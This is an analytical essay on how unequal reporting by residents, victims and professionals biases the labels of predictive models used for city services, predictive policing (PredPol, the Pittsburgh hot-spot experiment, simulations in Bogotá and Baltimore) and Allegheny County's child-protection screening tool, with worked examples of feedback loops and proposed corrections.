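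These calculations describe what a complaint-driven system would do, not how Kansas City treated its neighborhoods. Actual repairs per mile in 2017 were lowest in the richest quarter and second lowest in the poorest. The usual wait for a repair was four days in both under-reporting and over-reporting squares.

Kontokosta and Hong's finding that poorer neighborhoods prioritize more serious problems is based on shares of complaints. Street complaints made up a larger share of the total in richer neighborhoods, and complaints about property conditions made up a larger share in poorer ones. The finding is plausible, but shares are a weak test of it, because a neighborhood with many dangerous buildings will have a smaller share of street complaints even if its residents report every pothole.

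### Violations that inspectors find after a complaint

When complaints determine where inspectors go, as they do for heat violations in New York, who calls also affects the inspection results. The effect depends on how the analyst treats places that nobody inspected.

One option is to count them as having no violation. Even if inspectors make no mistakes, the model then learns $p(x)\,r(x)$, which is also what it would learn from the complaints themselves if none were false. In the earlier example, the city would record 60 violations in area A and 84 in area B, and would still rank B first.

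The other option, which Casey and colleagues chose, is to train only on places that had an inspection. With perfect inspectors who answer every call, the model then learns the probability of a problem given that somebody called:

$$P(Y=1\mid R=1,x)=\frac{p(x)\,r(x)}{p(x)\,r(x)+f(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)}.$$

One advantage of this is that the result stays the same if people in one neighborhood are twice as likely to call, whether or not anything is wrong, because both $r$ and $f$ double. The result depends on the ratio of $r$ to $f$, or how much more likely people are to call when there is a problem than when there isn't.

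Suppose two neighborhoods each have rat burrows on 20 percent of their blocks. In the first, people call from 40 percent of the blocks with burrows and 10 percent of those without, perhaps after seeing a single rat. Inspectors who answer the calls find burrows half the time. In the second, people call only when the problem seems obvious, from 10 percent of the blocks with burrows and 1 percent of those without. Inspectors there find burrows 71 percent of the time. A model trained on these inspections will rate the second neighborhood as far worse, although the same share of blocks have burrows in both. If nobody made false reports, as in areas A and B, every inspection would find a failure, and the results would not show which area had more failures.

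Public files do not always show which inspections followed a complaint. New York's rodent inspection data include both scheduled block-by-block visits and responses to 311 reports, without marking which is which. Balachandar and colleagues had to guess which visits were scheduled. They kept an inspection only if inspectors had visited many other buildings in the same census tract that week, because they assumed a complaint would have brought inspectors to just one or two. An analyst who uses the whole file to measure where the rats are will also be measuring, in part, where people chose to call 311.

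## Crime prediction from victims' reports

Police departments use prediction software to choose which small areas, called hot spots, to patrol. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated training PredPol, one of the best-known products, on drug arrests in Oakland. The simulated software kept sending officers to neighborhoods with many minority residents. PredPol's makers responded that it did not use arrests, drug offenses or traffic citations. The makers of a rival product, HunchLab, likewise said that they relied on crimes reported by victims. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether relying on victims' reports is enough to avoid bias.

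In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) make the argument more carefully than the companies did. For an experiment in Pittsburgh, they left out domestic incidents and predicted only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. They argue that people tend to report such crimes, whereas police learn of drug offenses mainly by looking for them. Whether a robbery gets reported also depends little on how many officers were already in the area, so extra patrols should not produce extra records.

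The point about patrols is right, because if victims and witnesses supply nearly all the records, a department can't make a neighborhood look more violent just by sending officers there. The claim that people tend to report serious violence is weaker, since surveys suggest that victims in American cities report only about half of aggravated assaults. More importantly, the argument does not show that people report at the same rate everywhere. A model free of police influence can still learn who calls the police. Fitzpatrick and colleagues accept this and recommend that cities look for reporting bias in their 911 data.

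### The Pittsburgh experiment

The researchers divided Pittsburgh into cells 500 feet on a side. Each week they selected 36 cells, about half a percent of the city, for extra patrols. Half were "chronic" hot spots, with the most serious violence over the previous 12 months. The others were "temporary" hot spots, where a neural network used recent crimes and 911 calls to predict a short-term rise above the cell's usual level.

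To measure the effect of the patrols, the researchers split each of the city's six police zones in two. Each week they told the police about the predicted hot spots in one half and withheld those in the other, then switched the halves. Hot spots that the police knew about received about 13 patrols a week, compared with 2 for the others.

Over a year, the patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the unpatrolled ones, a reduction of 25.3 percent, which implies about 71 crimes compared with 95. If crimes occurred independently, two equally dangerous sets of places would differ by that much about 6 percent of the time. The researchers' main analysis, which accounts for how many patrols each cell received, gives stronger evidence of an effect, but only for foot patrols. Officers made four arrests during or shortly after more than 24,000 patrols, so there is little sign that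 the program led to aggressive policing.

This is good evidence that foot patrols can reduce violence in places with many recorded crimes, but it does not show that the model chose the right places. Both the patrolled and the unpatrolled hot spots came from police records, and so did the crimes the researchers counted afterwards. A neighborhood with as much violence as these places, but whose residents rarely called the police, would have been less likely to enter the experiment.

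Fitzpatrick and colleagues also wanted to spread patrols more fairly. Over the year, temporary hot spots covered 9.0 percent of the city and chronic ones only 1.8 percent. Both kinds of hot spot still depend on reports.

### Simulated crime in Bogotá

Researchers need to know about unreported crimes to find out what a model misses, so Akpinar and colleagues created artificial data in which they knew about every crime. They based it on a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce, which asked roughly 10,000 people across the city's 19 urban districts whether they had been a victim of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had reported it. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent of people had been victims, and 13 to 33 percent of victims had reported the crime.

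The researchers generated six years of possible crimes on a map of the city. They deleted some at random until each district had the number that its population and victimization rate implied, scaled down to one-fortieth to save computing time. The remaining crimes represented the true crimes. The researchers then deleted more at random until the share left in each district matched its reporting rate, and those left represented the crimes the police knew about.

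They used these data to train a self-exciting point process, the kind of model behind PredPol. It comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock often leads to others nearby. Crime can behave in a similar way, since burglars return to the same streets and gang shootings provoke retaliation. In a simple version for a single area, the predicted number of crimes per day at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

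Here $\mu$ is the area's background rate and $t_i$ is the time of each earlier recorded crime. Each recorded crime immediately raises the predicted rate by $\theta\omega$, and the increase then fades at a speed set by $\omega$. Over time, this adds $\theta$ to the total number of crimes predicted. Suppose $\mu=0.1$, $\theta=0.3$ and $\omega=0.1$. A recorded crime then raises the prediction from 0.1 to 0.13 crimes a day, and about half of that increase is left after a week. The Bogotá model also raises the prediction for places near a recorded crime, but unreported crimes don't affect its predictions.

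Akpinar and colleagues trained the model on about four years of simulated crimes. For each of the next 189 days, it predicted crime in squares a kilometer wide and picked the 50 with the most as hot spots. When they trained it on all the crimes, it put about the right number of hot spots in each district. When they trained it only on reported crimes, Usaquén, the district with the highest victimization rate and the lowest reporting rate, got 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where victims reported more often, got 126.1 percent, or about three extra hot spots a day.

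The table shows four of the districts. The numbers of victims and reports follow from the survey rates and each district's population. The last column gives the average lowest true crime rate at which the model chose a square as a hot spot, in scaled-down crimes per day.

| District | Victimization rate | Reporting rate | Victims in six months | Reports in six months | Crime rate needed for a hot spot |
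|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 90,400 | 11,700 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 44,900 | 6,700 | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 36,200 | 11,600 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 141,500 | 39,600 | 0.27 |

Usaquén had two and a half times as many victims as Puente Aranda but almost the same number of reports. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. The results were similar with a simple moving average of past crimes, so the problem is not specific to the self-exciting model.

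#### Why dividing by the reporting rate is not enough

If a city knows that only 13 percent of victims in Usaquén report crimes, it could divide the model's predictions there by 0.13. Akpinar and colleagues tried this for every district. The correction brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the true number, but the model often chose the wrong squares within a district.

Chance explains much of this. When victims report 13 percent of crimes, a square with ten crimes has a 25 percent chance of producing no reports, and a square with five crimes has a 13 percent chance of producing at least two. Dividing by 0.13 turns two reports into an estimate of about 15 crimes but leaves zero reports at zero. A single rate for the whole district also can't correct for any differences in reporting between its streets. For that, a city would need a separate survey of each small area,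 which would be extremely expensive.

#### How far the Bogotá result goes

The simulation shows that victims' reports can skew a model's predictions even when police patrols don't affect the data. The simulation is less reliable as a guide to which parts of Bogotá have too few police, because only about an eighth of the survey's respondents had been victims, an average of about 66 per district. With samples that small, chance alone could move a district's reporting rate by about ten percentage points in either direction. The true differences between districts may therefore be smaller than the ones in the simulation.

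The survey also recorded where victims lived, not necessarily where the crimes happened. Someone from Usaquén who was robbed downtown would count as a victim in Usaquén. The simulation leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. Where patrols deter crime, reports will fall, and the model may move officers away from places that still need them.

The errors also did not simply favor the rich. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Kennedy is mostly working and lower class. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's reporting rate may be low partly because it has more burglary and theft, which victims may take less seriously than violence. If so, a model that predicted only serious violence, like the one in Pittsburgh, might make smaller errors there. The simulation cannot test this because it treats all crimes as one type. The companies' defense is still strongest when predictions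 are restricted to crimes that nearly everyone reports, but few crimes apart from homicide and car theft come close to being reported that often.

### How patrols can reinforce their own records

Many police databases also include crimes that officers discover on patrol. Ensign and colleagues explain the resulting feedback loop with an urn model from probability theory. In the earlier example of a town with a north and a south side, the urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in the north and a black ball for each one in the south. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the side it stands for. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

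Suppose that both sides have the same amount of crime, that every patrol finds one, and that the urn starts with one ball of each color. On the first day, the police are equally likely to go north or south. If they go north, they add a red ball, so the chance of going north again is two in three. After a second patrol in the north it is three in four, and after a third it is four in five. The chance of three northern patrols in a row is

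$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34=\frac14,$$

and three southern patrols in a row are just as likely. Half of all such towns will therefore have an 80 percent chance of patrolling one particular side on the fourth day, although the two sides are identical. In the long run the split settles down, but with this start it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. A longer history makes the outcome less random without making it more accurate, so a town that starts with a 60–40 split will probably stay close to it.

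When one side has more crime, the split does not settle until that side gets every patrol. Suppose that 100 patrols in the north find 20 crimes on average and 100 in the south find 10. The police start with 50 records from each side and divide 100 patrols a week in proportion to the records. These are the average results:

| Week | Patrols north / south | Crimes found north / south | Total records north / south |
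|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 5 | 60 / 55 |
| 2 | 52 / 48 | 10.4 / 4.8 | 70.4 / 59.8 |
| 3 | 54 / 46 | 10.8 / 4.6 | 81.3 / 64.4 |

Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give the north two-thirds of them. The north reaches that share after about 12 weeks. But it then has twice as many patrols, and each finds twice as many crimes, so its share keeps rising. It reaches 90 percent after about four and a half years and then approaches 100 percent.

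Ensign and colleagues prove that the same thing eventually happens even if patrols find crime 10 percent of the time on one side and 11 percent on the other. "Eventually" can be a very long time, however. If $N$ and $S$ are the numbers of records, $N_0$ and $S_0$ their starting values, and $\lambda_N$ and $\lambda_S$ the chances of finding a crime, then on average

$$\frac{N}{N_0}\approx\left(\frac{S}{S_0}\right)^{\lambda_N/\lambda_S}.$$

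If the two sides have chances of 11 and 10 percent and start with equal records, the records of the side with the 10 percent chance would have to grow more than three-billion-fold before the other side got 90 percent of the patrols, which would not happen in a real police department.

The feedback loop runs much faster if the model discards old records, because the early data, which are more balanced, no longer affect its predictions. PredPol trains on records from a limited period, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1 percent chance of being removed each day. They used estimates of drug crime in two parts of Oakland. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols went to the part with more crime, although it had only 57 percent of the crime.

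#### Why reports weaken the loop

Residents of both sides can report crimes every day, wherever the police are. In the earlier example, the north has twice as much crime. If two-thirds of patrols go there and reports reflect the true crime rates, the ratio of north to south is two to one in reports but four to one in discoveries. If reports and discoveries count equally, the combined records overstate the north's share of crime, and too many of the next patrols go there.

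The split settles when the north's share of new records equals its share of patrols, $y$:

$$y=\frac{20y+20}{20y+10(1-y)+20+10}.$$

The terms with $y$ are discoveries and the others are reports. The solution is about 0.73, so the north gets 73 percent of patrols instead of 67. The error is much smaller than when the police use only discoveries, but it does not go away.

All this assumes that residents of both sides are equally likely to report a crime. Suppose instead that the two sides have the same amount of crime but southerners report half as often. The equation becomes

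$$y=\frac{20y+20}{20y+20(1-y)+20+10},$$

and the solution is two-thirds. That is exactly the split that the reports alone would give. One might expect the officers' own discoveries to show that the south has just as much crime, but the officers find more in the north because the reports have sent them there more often.

#### Discarding some of the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction. When officers find a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the ball has the other side's color. The department therefore ignores a larger share of the discoveries from places that police visit more often.

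Suppose the two sides have equal crime, but the north gets 90 of 100 patrols, and a fifth of patrols find a crime. Officers find 18 crimes in the north and 2 in the south. The department keeps 10 percent of the northern records and 90 percent of the southern ones, which leaves an average of 1.8 from each side. It could get the same balance without discarding any records by giving each discovery less weight the more patrols its side gets.

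The correction changes the data that go into a model, so a department could use it without access to the vendor's code. When the researchers applied it to PredPol in simulations, the predictions were still noisy, but they varied around the correct split instead of moving further and further from it. The researchers left the reported crimes in the data because patrols had not produced them. The method therefore needs accurate records of where officers went and which crimes they found themselves. It also can't replace reports that residents never made, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may not work if reports do not follow the true crime rates.

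#### The Baltimore simulation

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) asked whether PredPol is worse than the ordinary crime maps it was meant to replace. They treated Baltimore's crime records as complete and accurate, and simulated 300 days of patrols starting in January 2019. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime there. In half of the scenarios, each crime also had a 40 percent chance of being reported to the police.

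The researchers compared PredPol with maps of crime density based on either the past month or a longer history. They ran eight scenarios that varied the number of officers, the use of reports and the types of crime. PredPol led officers to the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios, and in five it came closest to giving Black and white neighborhoods the same average share of police. But inequality between individual neighborhoods grew over time in all eight scenarios with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the longer one. A short trial of PredPol might therefore underestimate the inequality it would eventually produce.

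PredPol's patrols mostly drifted toward white neighborhoods when the data included all crimes, but they drifted toward Black neighborhoods when it included only aggravated assaults. In the second case, most of the neighborhoods that got more than their share of police were Black. Predicting serious violence, as the Pittsburgh researchers recommend, would not by itself prevent a feedback loop if the data included many crimes that police discovered themselves.

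The simulation probably exaggerates the loop, though, because it gives each officer a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime. Officers at the scene make only a small share of real crime reports, far less than that chance would produce. The simulation also can't test the defense based on victims' reports, because it uses the same 40 percent reporting rate for every neighborhood and type of crime, which makes the reports a smaller but unbiased sample of the crimes. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that different rates would affect the results.

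### Models that try to allow for under-reporting

Wu and Frias-Martinez built a neural network to estimate reporting and crime at the same time. One part predicts the true number of crimes in a census tract from past crimes and from mobile phone data on people's movements. The other estimates the reporting rate from social conditions, such as poverty and unemployment for property crime and the share of foreign-born residents for violent crime. During training, the network multiplies the two estimates and compares the product with the number of crimes that police recorded. It uses only the estimate of true crime to choose the next day's hot spots.

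They tested it on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, using several measures of whether predictions treated white and minority residents differently. In 69 percent of the comparisons for property crime and 85 percent for violent crime, the gaps were more than 5 percent smaller than those from a similar network that ignored under-reporting. Accuracy usually fell. For property crime, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed crimes, fell from 0.54 to 0.44 in Minneapolis but stayed at 0.36 in Chicago.

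Wu and Frias-Martinez could test the model only against recorded crimes, so its lower accuracy does not show that it is worse, and nobody can tell whether its estimates of true crime are accurate.

The gaps shrank largely because fewer minority residents lived in predicted hot spots. This is also puzzling, because if crime where they live often goes unreported, a correction should predict more crime there. The model may have estimated that people there report more often, which is possible, since Black victims report a larger share of violent crimes in national surveys. But it could have produced the same estimate if poverty was associated with more crime. The network would then count some of the extra crime in poor areas as extra reporting and remove it from the prediction. Boxer and colleagues' heating model has the same weakness.

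The Pittsburgh researchers advise against using poverty or race to predict crime. Wu and Frias-Martinez use poverty to estimate reporting instead, but this still changes which neighborhoods the model selects. A department that adopted such a model would have to explain to residents why their poverty affected how many police their neighborhood got.

#### Looking for unusual records in Mexico City

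In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) have the more modest aim of finding areas whose records seem odd enough to deserve a closer look, rather than estimating how many crimes are missing. They divided 1.86 million crime records from Mexico City among 1,058 hexagonal areas and profiled each one by the times, days and types of its crimes, and by features such as how long people took to report them.

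A neural network then found the 32 most similar areas for each hexagon, many of them far away. The researchers compared the area's profile $\mathbf p_i$ with the weighted average profile of those peers, $\bar{\mathbf p}_i$, using

$$D_i=1-\mathbf p_i\cdot\bar{\mathbf p}_i.$$

A higher score means a less typical profile. The researchers flagged the 53 areas with the highest scores, the top 5 percent. Of these, 45 stayed on the list whether the score was based on 10, 16, 22, 32 or 45 peers.

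The five areas with the highest scores all had fewer recorded crimes than their peers, as one would expect if people there under-reported. But they had only 32 to 45 records each, while the average area had about 1,760. When 33 crimes are spread over 24 hours, a few of them can change the hourly profile a great deal, so these areas may look unusual only because they have so few records. Changing the number of peers does not test for this, because the area's own records stay the same. A more informative test would be to divide the records into two periods and see whether the method flags the same areas in both.

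The method can also miss severe under-reporting. If victims in one area report every type of crime half as often as victims elsewhere, the mix of crimes and their timing will look normal, so the score will not rise. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues point out that the method may also miss a problem an area shares with its peers. They recommend checking flagged areas against victimization surveys or other outside evidence, and do not treat a flag as proof of under-reporting. A city could use the flags to decide where to survey, as long as it also surveyed some unflagged areas.

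### What became of the systems

PredPol is no longer on the market. Los Angeles, one of its first customers, stopped using it in 2020. The company, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Pittsburgh suspended its hot-spot program by mid-2020, even though violence had fallen during the experiment.

Police elsewhere remain interested in the idea. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026), 30 police officers, community representatives and academics in the UK discussed 13 uses of AI. All three groups that rated hot-spot prediction called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Most participants came through a police program on racial disparities, so they were not a random sample, but they included people with good reason to be skeptical.

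Jorgensen and colleagues also write that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have found no evidence that they prevent crime. But one of the trials they cite, in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a different model, and the Pittsburgh experiment did find a reduction in crime. The lack of transparency they describe is more troubling. By 2025, only two UK police forces had published records under the government's standard for algorithmic tools, which police don't have to follow. Without such records, residents can't find out whether a local hot-spot map uses victims' reports, officers' discoveries or both.

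## Child-protection hotline calls and hospital records as outcomes

Child abuse and neglect are even harder to count than the crimes that police departments try to predict. Many victims are too young to call anyone, and the National Crime Victimization Survey does not interview children under 12. Child-protection agencies depend on adults to call a hotline. Some callers are mandated reporters, such as teachers, doctors and police officers, whom the law requires to report suspected maltreatment. Others are relatives, neighbors or people who stay anonymous.

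Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe what happens after a hotline call in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. State staff first classify each report, or referral. If it alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. The other referrals, about three in four, mostly allege neglect. For these, a county employee called a screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor approves the decision. If the county investigates, an investigator visits the home and talks to people who know the family. In severe cases, a court may order the child's removal to foster care.

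From 2010 to 2019, the county investigated 44 percent of the neglect referrals in the researchers' sample. The last column of the table is calculated from their totals.

| Who made the referral | Share of neglect referrals | Share the county investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | 22% | 47% |
| Relatives | 17% | 42% |
| Schools | 13% | 42% |
| Anonymous callers | 13% | 31% |
| Police and other legal staff | 12% | 69% |
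| Medical staff | 9% | 51% |
| Therapists | 8% | 27% |
| Community members | 5% | 37% |

Police may call about more serious problems than anonymous callers do, or screeners may trust police more. The law also affects the number of calls, and in 2014 Pennsylvania widened its definition of child abuse and its list of mandated reporters.

### A new referral as the label

In August 2016, the county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help screeners decide which neglect referrals to investigate. The tool gives each child in the household a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about everyone the referral names. The screener sees only the highest score.

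*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the two models in the tool's first version. One predicted whether a court would remove the child within two years if the county investigated. The other predicted whether somebody would refer the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The screener saw the higher of the two scores, so a family could get a high score only because the tool predicted another referral.

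Another hotline call is weak evidence that a child was harmed. Vaithianathan and colleagues noticed that custody disputes, and other situations where people call repeatedly about the same thing, could produce high scores on the second model. The model also overrepresented Black children, because referral is the most racially unequal step in the process. About half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its residents are Black. Screeners felt that many high-scoring calls did not need an investigation. When the researchers compared the scores with hospital records, the second model added nothing useful to the first. The county dropped the second model in November 2018.

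The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had defended this label in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), arguing that new referrals are independent of the agency because they come from the community. The agency may have no influence over who calls, but some families are still much more likely than others to be reported. The makers of crime prediction software made a similar argument about victims' reports, and it has the same weakness.

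Families who use many public services meet more people who might report them. Suppose that two children suffer the same neglect. One regularly sees only a teacher outside the family, while the other sees a teacher, a therapist, a shelter worker, a nurse and a family support worker. If each professional has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing the neglect and reporting it, the first child has a 10 percent chance of a referral and the second has about a 41 percent chance. Contact with more professionals also makes mistaken referrals more likely. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting a child who is well cared for, seeing five of them instead of one raises the chance of a mistaken referral from 1 percent to about 5 percent.

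The tool's inputs can add to this problem. They include jail records, publicly funded mental health care and previous allegations, substantiated or not. A spiteful call can therefore raise a family's score the next time somebody calls. Parents who pay for private therapy leave no such record. Virginia Eubanks makes a related criticism in *Automating Inequality*. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) summarizes it as the charge that such tools oversample the poor. The second version of the tool no longer used records of public benefits, but only because the data had changed.

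Referrals do carry some information about danger. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* cites research in which even unsubstantiated reports strongly predicted later substantiated investigations, fatal injuries and emergency visits. An agency should therefore consider a child's past referrals, but it should not treat a new referral as proof that it was wrong not to investigate the last one. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) came close to this in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, their evaluation of the tool for the county. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody referred the child again within two months, even if the child was badly neglected.

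### Removal as the label

Since late 2018, the tool has predicted only removal within two years. This is a better label, because a court is unlikely to remove a child over a trivial complaint. But removal is still a court's decision about a family, not a measure of what happened to the child. A child who suffers serious harm counts as a negative if the abusive adult moves out and the court leaves the child at home, while a child removed by mistake counts as a positive.

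The county replies that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency, since a judge decides and everyone involved has a lawyer. But the judge sees only the families the agency brings to court. A screener must first choose to investigate, and an investigator must then conclude that the child is in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study by Baron and others, who found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Baron and others attributed up to 19 percent of this difference to screeners. A model trained on such removals would treat some of this difference as a difference in risk.

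The meaning of removal can also change over time. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) explains that many families reach the agency with needs that do not endanger their children. Since 2023, the county has offered these families help during the investigation, without first opening a case. In the latest fiscal year, 1,759 families received this help, and 78 percent of them avoided a case. The county credits this and other prevention programs with reducing removals. If it now helps families whose children it would once have removed, a model trained on older removals will overestimate how many children the county will remove today, even if families' problems are the same.

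Investigations also change what happens to children. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe an analyst who wants to know which children would have another referral if the county did not investigate. Some children in the old records had no further referral because an investigation brought them help. A model trained on every record would class such children as low-risk, and the screener might then dismiss the calls where an investigation would help most.

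The remedy is to train only on the cases that the county did not investigate. Let $T=0$ for these cases, let $R=1$ if somebody refers the child again, and let $R_0$ be what $R$ would be without an investigation. Then

$$P(R_0=1\mid x)=P(R=1\mid x,\,T=0),$$

provided that the investigated and uninvestigated children with the same recorded traits $x$ would have had the same chance of another referral. Analysts who have a language model write their code should check this step. Without a hint in the prompt, the newer models that Zhang and Coston tested handled it correctly in only 23 percent of their child-welfare answers.

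To predict removal, Vaithianathan and colleagues reversed this approach. They used only the 45,801 child records, out of 82,211, in which the county had investigated, because the tool predicts what would happen with an investigation. This assumes that investigated families face the same risk as uninvestigated families with similar records, which is doubtful because screeners hear things that are never recorded in the data. If a caller sounds frightened, the screener may investigate a family whose records look ordinary. The model then learns about ordinary-looking families mostly from the cases that worried a screener, and may overestimate the risk to the rest.

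The tool is still in use. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the third version, which the county introduced in July 2019, as the latest. A score of 18 or more normally triggers an investigation if the household includes a child under 16, although a supervisor can override this. The county describes the score inconsistently. One web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls it the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years." Another county page with the same title calls it the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare, which is much closer to what the model predicts.

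### Comparing the scores with hospital injuries

Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that a model trained on removals might predict how the system responds to a family instead of how much danger the child is in. To test this, they linked the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Most children in the county use this hospital, whether their families are rich or poor, so its records are less skewed toward poor families than public-service records are.

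Vaithianathan's team published a fuller study in 2020 of 47,305 children referred to the county between April 2010 and May 2016. The researchers compared children in the top 5 percent of removal risk with those in the bottom half and counted how many had an emergency visit or hospital stay for an injury.

| Children with a hospital encounter, per 100 | Top 5% of scores | Bottom 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
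| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury recorded as abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

They also used cancer visits as a placebo test. Neglect doesn't cause childhood cancer, so if high-scoring children also had more cancer visits, the scores might just identify families who use this hospital more. The researchers found no such association.

This is good evidence that the scores contain real information about danger to children, but the scores are not precise. About 98 of every 100 children in the top group had no hospital record of an abusive injury. Among 10,000 referred children, the top group and the bottom half would each contain about ten with such an injury, because the bottom half is ten times as large.

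The 2019 report on the second version gives results by race, comparing referrals that met the high-risk rule, about a quarter of the total, with all others. The figures are odds ratios, so 1.73 means that the odds of a later hospital encounter were 73 percent higher for the high-risk group.

| Hospital encounter after the referral | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
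| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury recorded as abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

A high score was a weaker sign of injury for Black children. This may be because Black families have more contact with the agencies that supply the tool's data, so some of their high scores reflect contact rather than danger. The hospital data can't show whether this is the reason.

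Vaithianathan and colleagues concluded that the scores had no strong correlation with cancer. That is true for children as a whole, but among children who were not Black the odds ratio was 1.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.16 to 2.43. The placebo test therefore failed for the group in which the tool seemed to work best. Childhood cancer is rare, so this may be chance, but high-scoring children in this group may also have been more likely to use the hospital. If so, some of the racial difference in the injury results comes from hospital use rather than from how well the tool detects danger.

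### What hospital records miss

The main advantage of an injury record is that it does not require a hotline call, but most neglect does not cause an injury. The most common allegation in the county's neglect referrals is inadequate physical care, at 29 percent, followed by a caregiver's substance abuse, at 22 percent. A child who is often hungry or alone may never need hospital care. *Medical Treatment Following Victimization in a National Sample of Children and Youth* (2021) notes that only a portion of violence against children leads to a medical visit. Someone also has to take an injured child to the hospital, and a parent who caused the injury has a reason not to.

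An analyst who counts only injuries that doctors record as abuse relies on doctors to recognize abuse. In England, Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012), in *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, examined 260,294 hospital admissions of children under five for fractures or head and neck injuries. Only 3.2 percent had a code related to maltreatment, and nobody knows how many more should have had one. Hospitals also differ in how they screen for maltreatment. In a survey of emergency departments, *Recognition of child maltreatment in emergency departments in Europe* found that 29 percent used a screening tool, and nearly half of these used it only when staff already suspected maltreatment.

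Doctors' suspicions may also depend on race. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies, the latest from 2002, in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to miss it if the child was white. They also cite later work suggesting that most of the racial gap in child protection reflects real differences in risk, linked to poverty. If doctors do miss more abuse of white children, abuse codes carry some of the same bias as hotline calls. The codes are also not fully independent of the hotline, because a doctor who diagnoses abuse must report it. Medical staff made 16 percent of the county's abuse referrals.

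Counting all injuries avoids most of these judgments, but it also includes accidents such as bicycle falls. The two measures have different faults, so it is reassuring that both rose with the score. Placing children in foster care probably weakens the association, since it separates them from whoever was hurting them at home.

Hospital records are most useful when researchers can compare similar families. In Larimer County, Colorado, Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether child-protection workers could see a similar risk score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced hospital stays for injuries. Because the referrals shown with a score were chosen at random, differences between families in coding or hospital use can't easily explain the result. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) also reports that the Colorado tool cut the gap in these hospital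 stays between Black and white children by 56 percent. This figure is much less certain because only 4 percent of the children in that system were Black.

### The dispute over the tool

Critics of the Allegheny tool object to more than its label. Parents, lawyers and social workers in discussion groups said that such models extend surveillance, repeat existing racism and use up money that could go to families. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the Justice Department was looking into whether the tool might discriminate against families with disabilities. A couple with intellectual disabilities has since sued the county for taking their infant daughter, and in 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. According to the advocacy group NCCPR (2026), the couple's lawyers claim that a caseworker told their clients, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county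 maintains that investigators and caseworkers never see the score.

The developers' main reply is that people were making these decisions badly before the tool. According to the county, screeners had dismissed one in four of the highest-risk referrals and investigated almost half of the lowest-risk ones. The hospital results are better support than this comparison, which is partly circular because the tool determined which referrals were high-risk.

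The two sides disagree less about race than they appear to. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research by Cheng, Stapleton and others, who found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, object that the county never meant it to work without people. They compared decisions before and after its introduction. Referrals involving Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by about 3 points, and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. Both findings can be true, because a biased tool may still make its users more consistent than they were without it.

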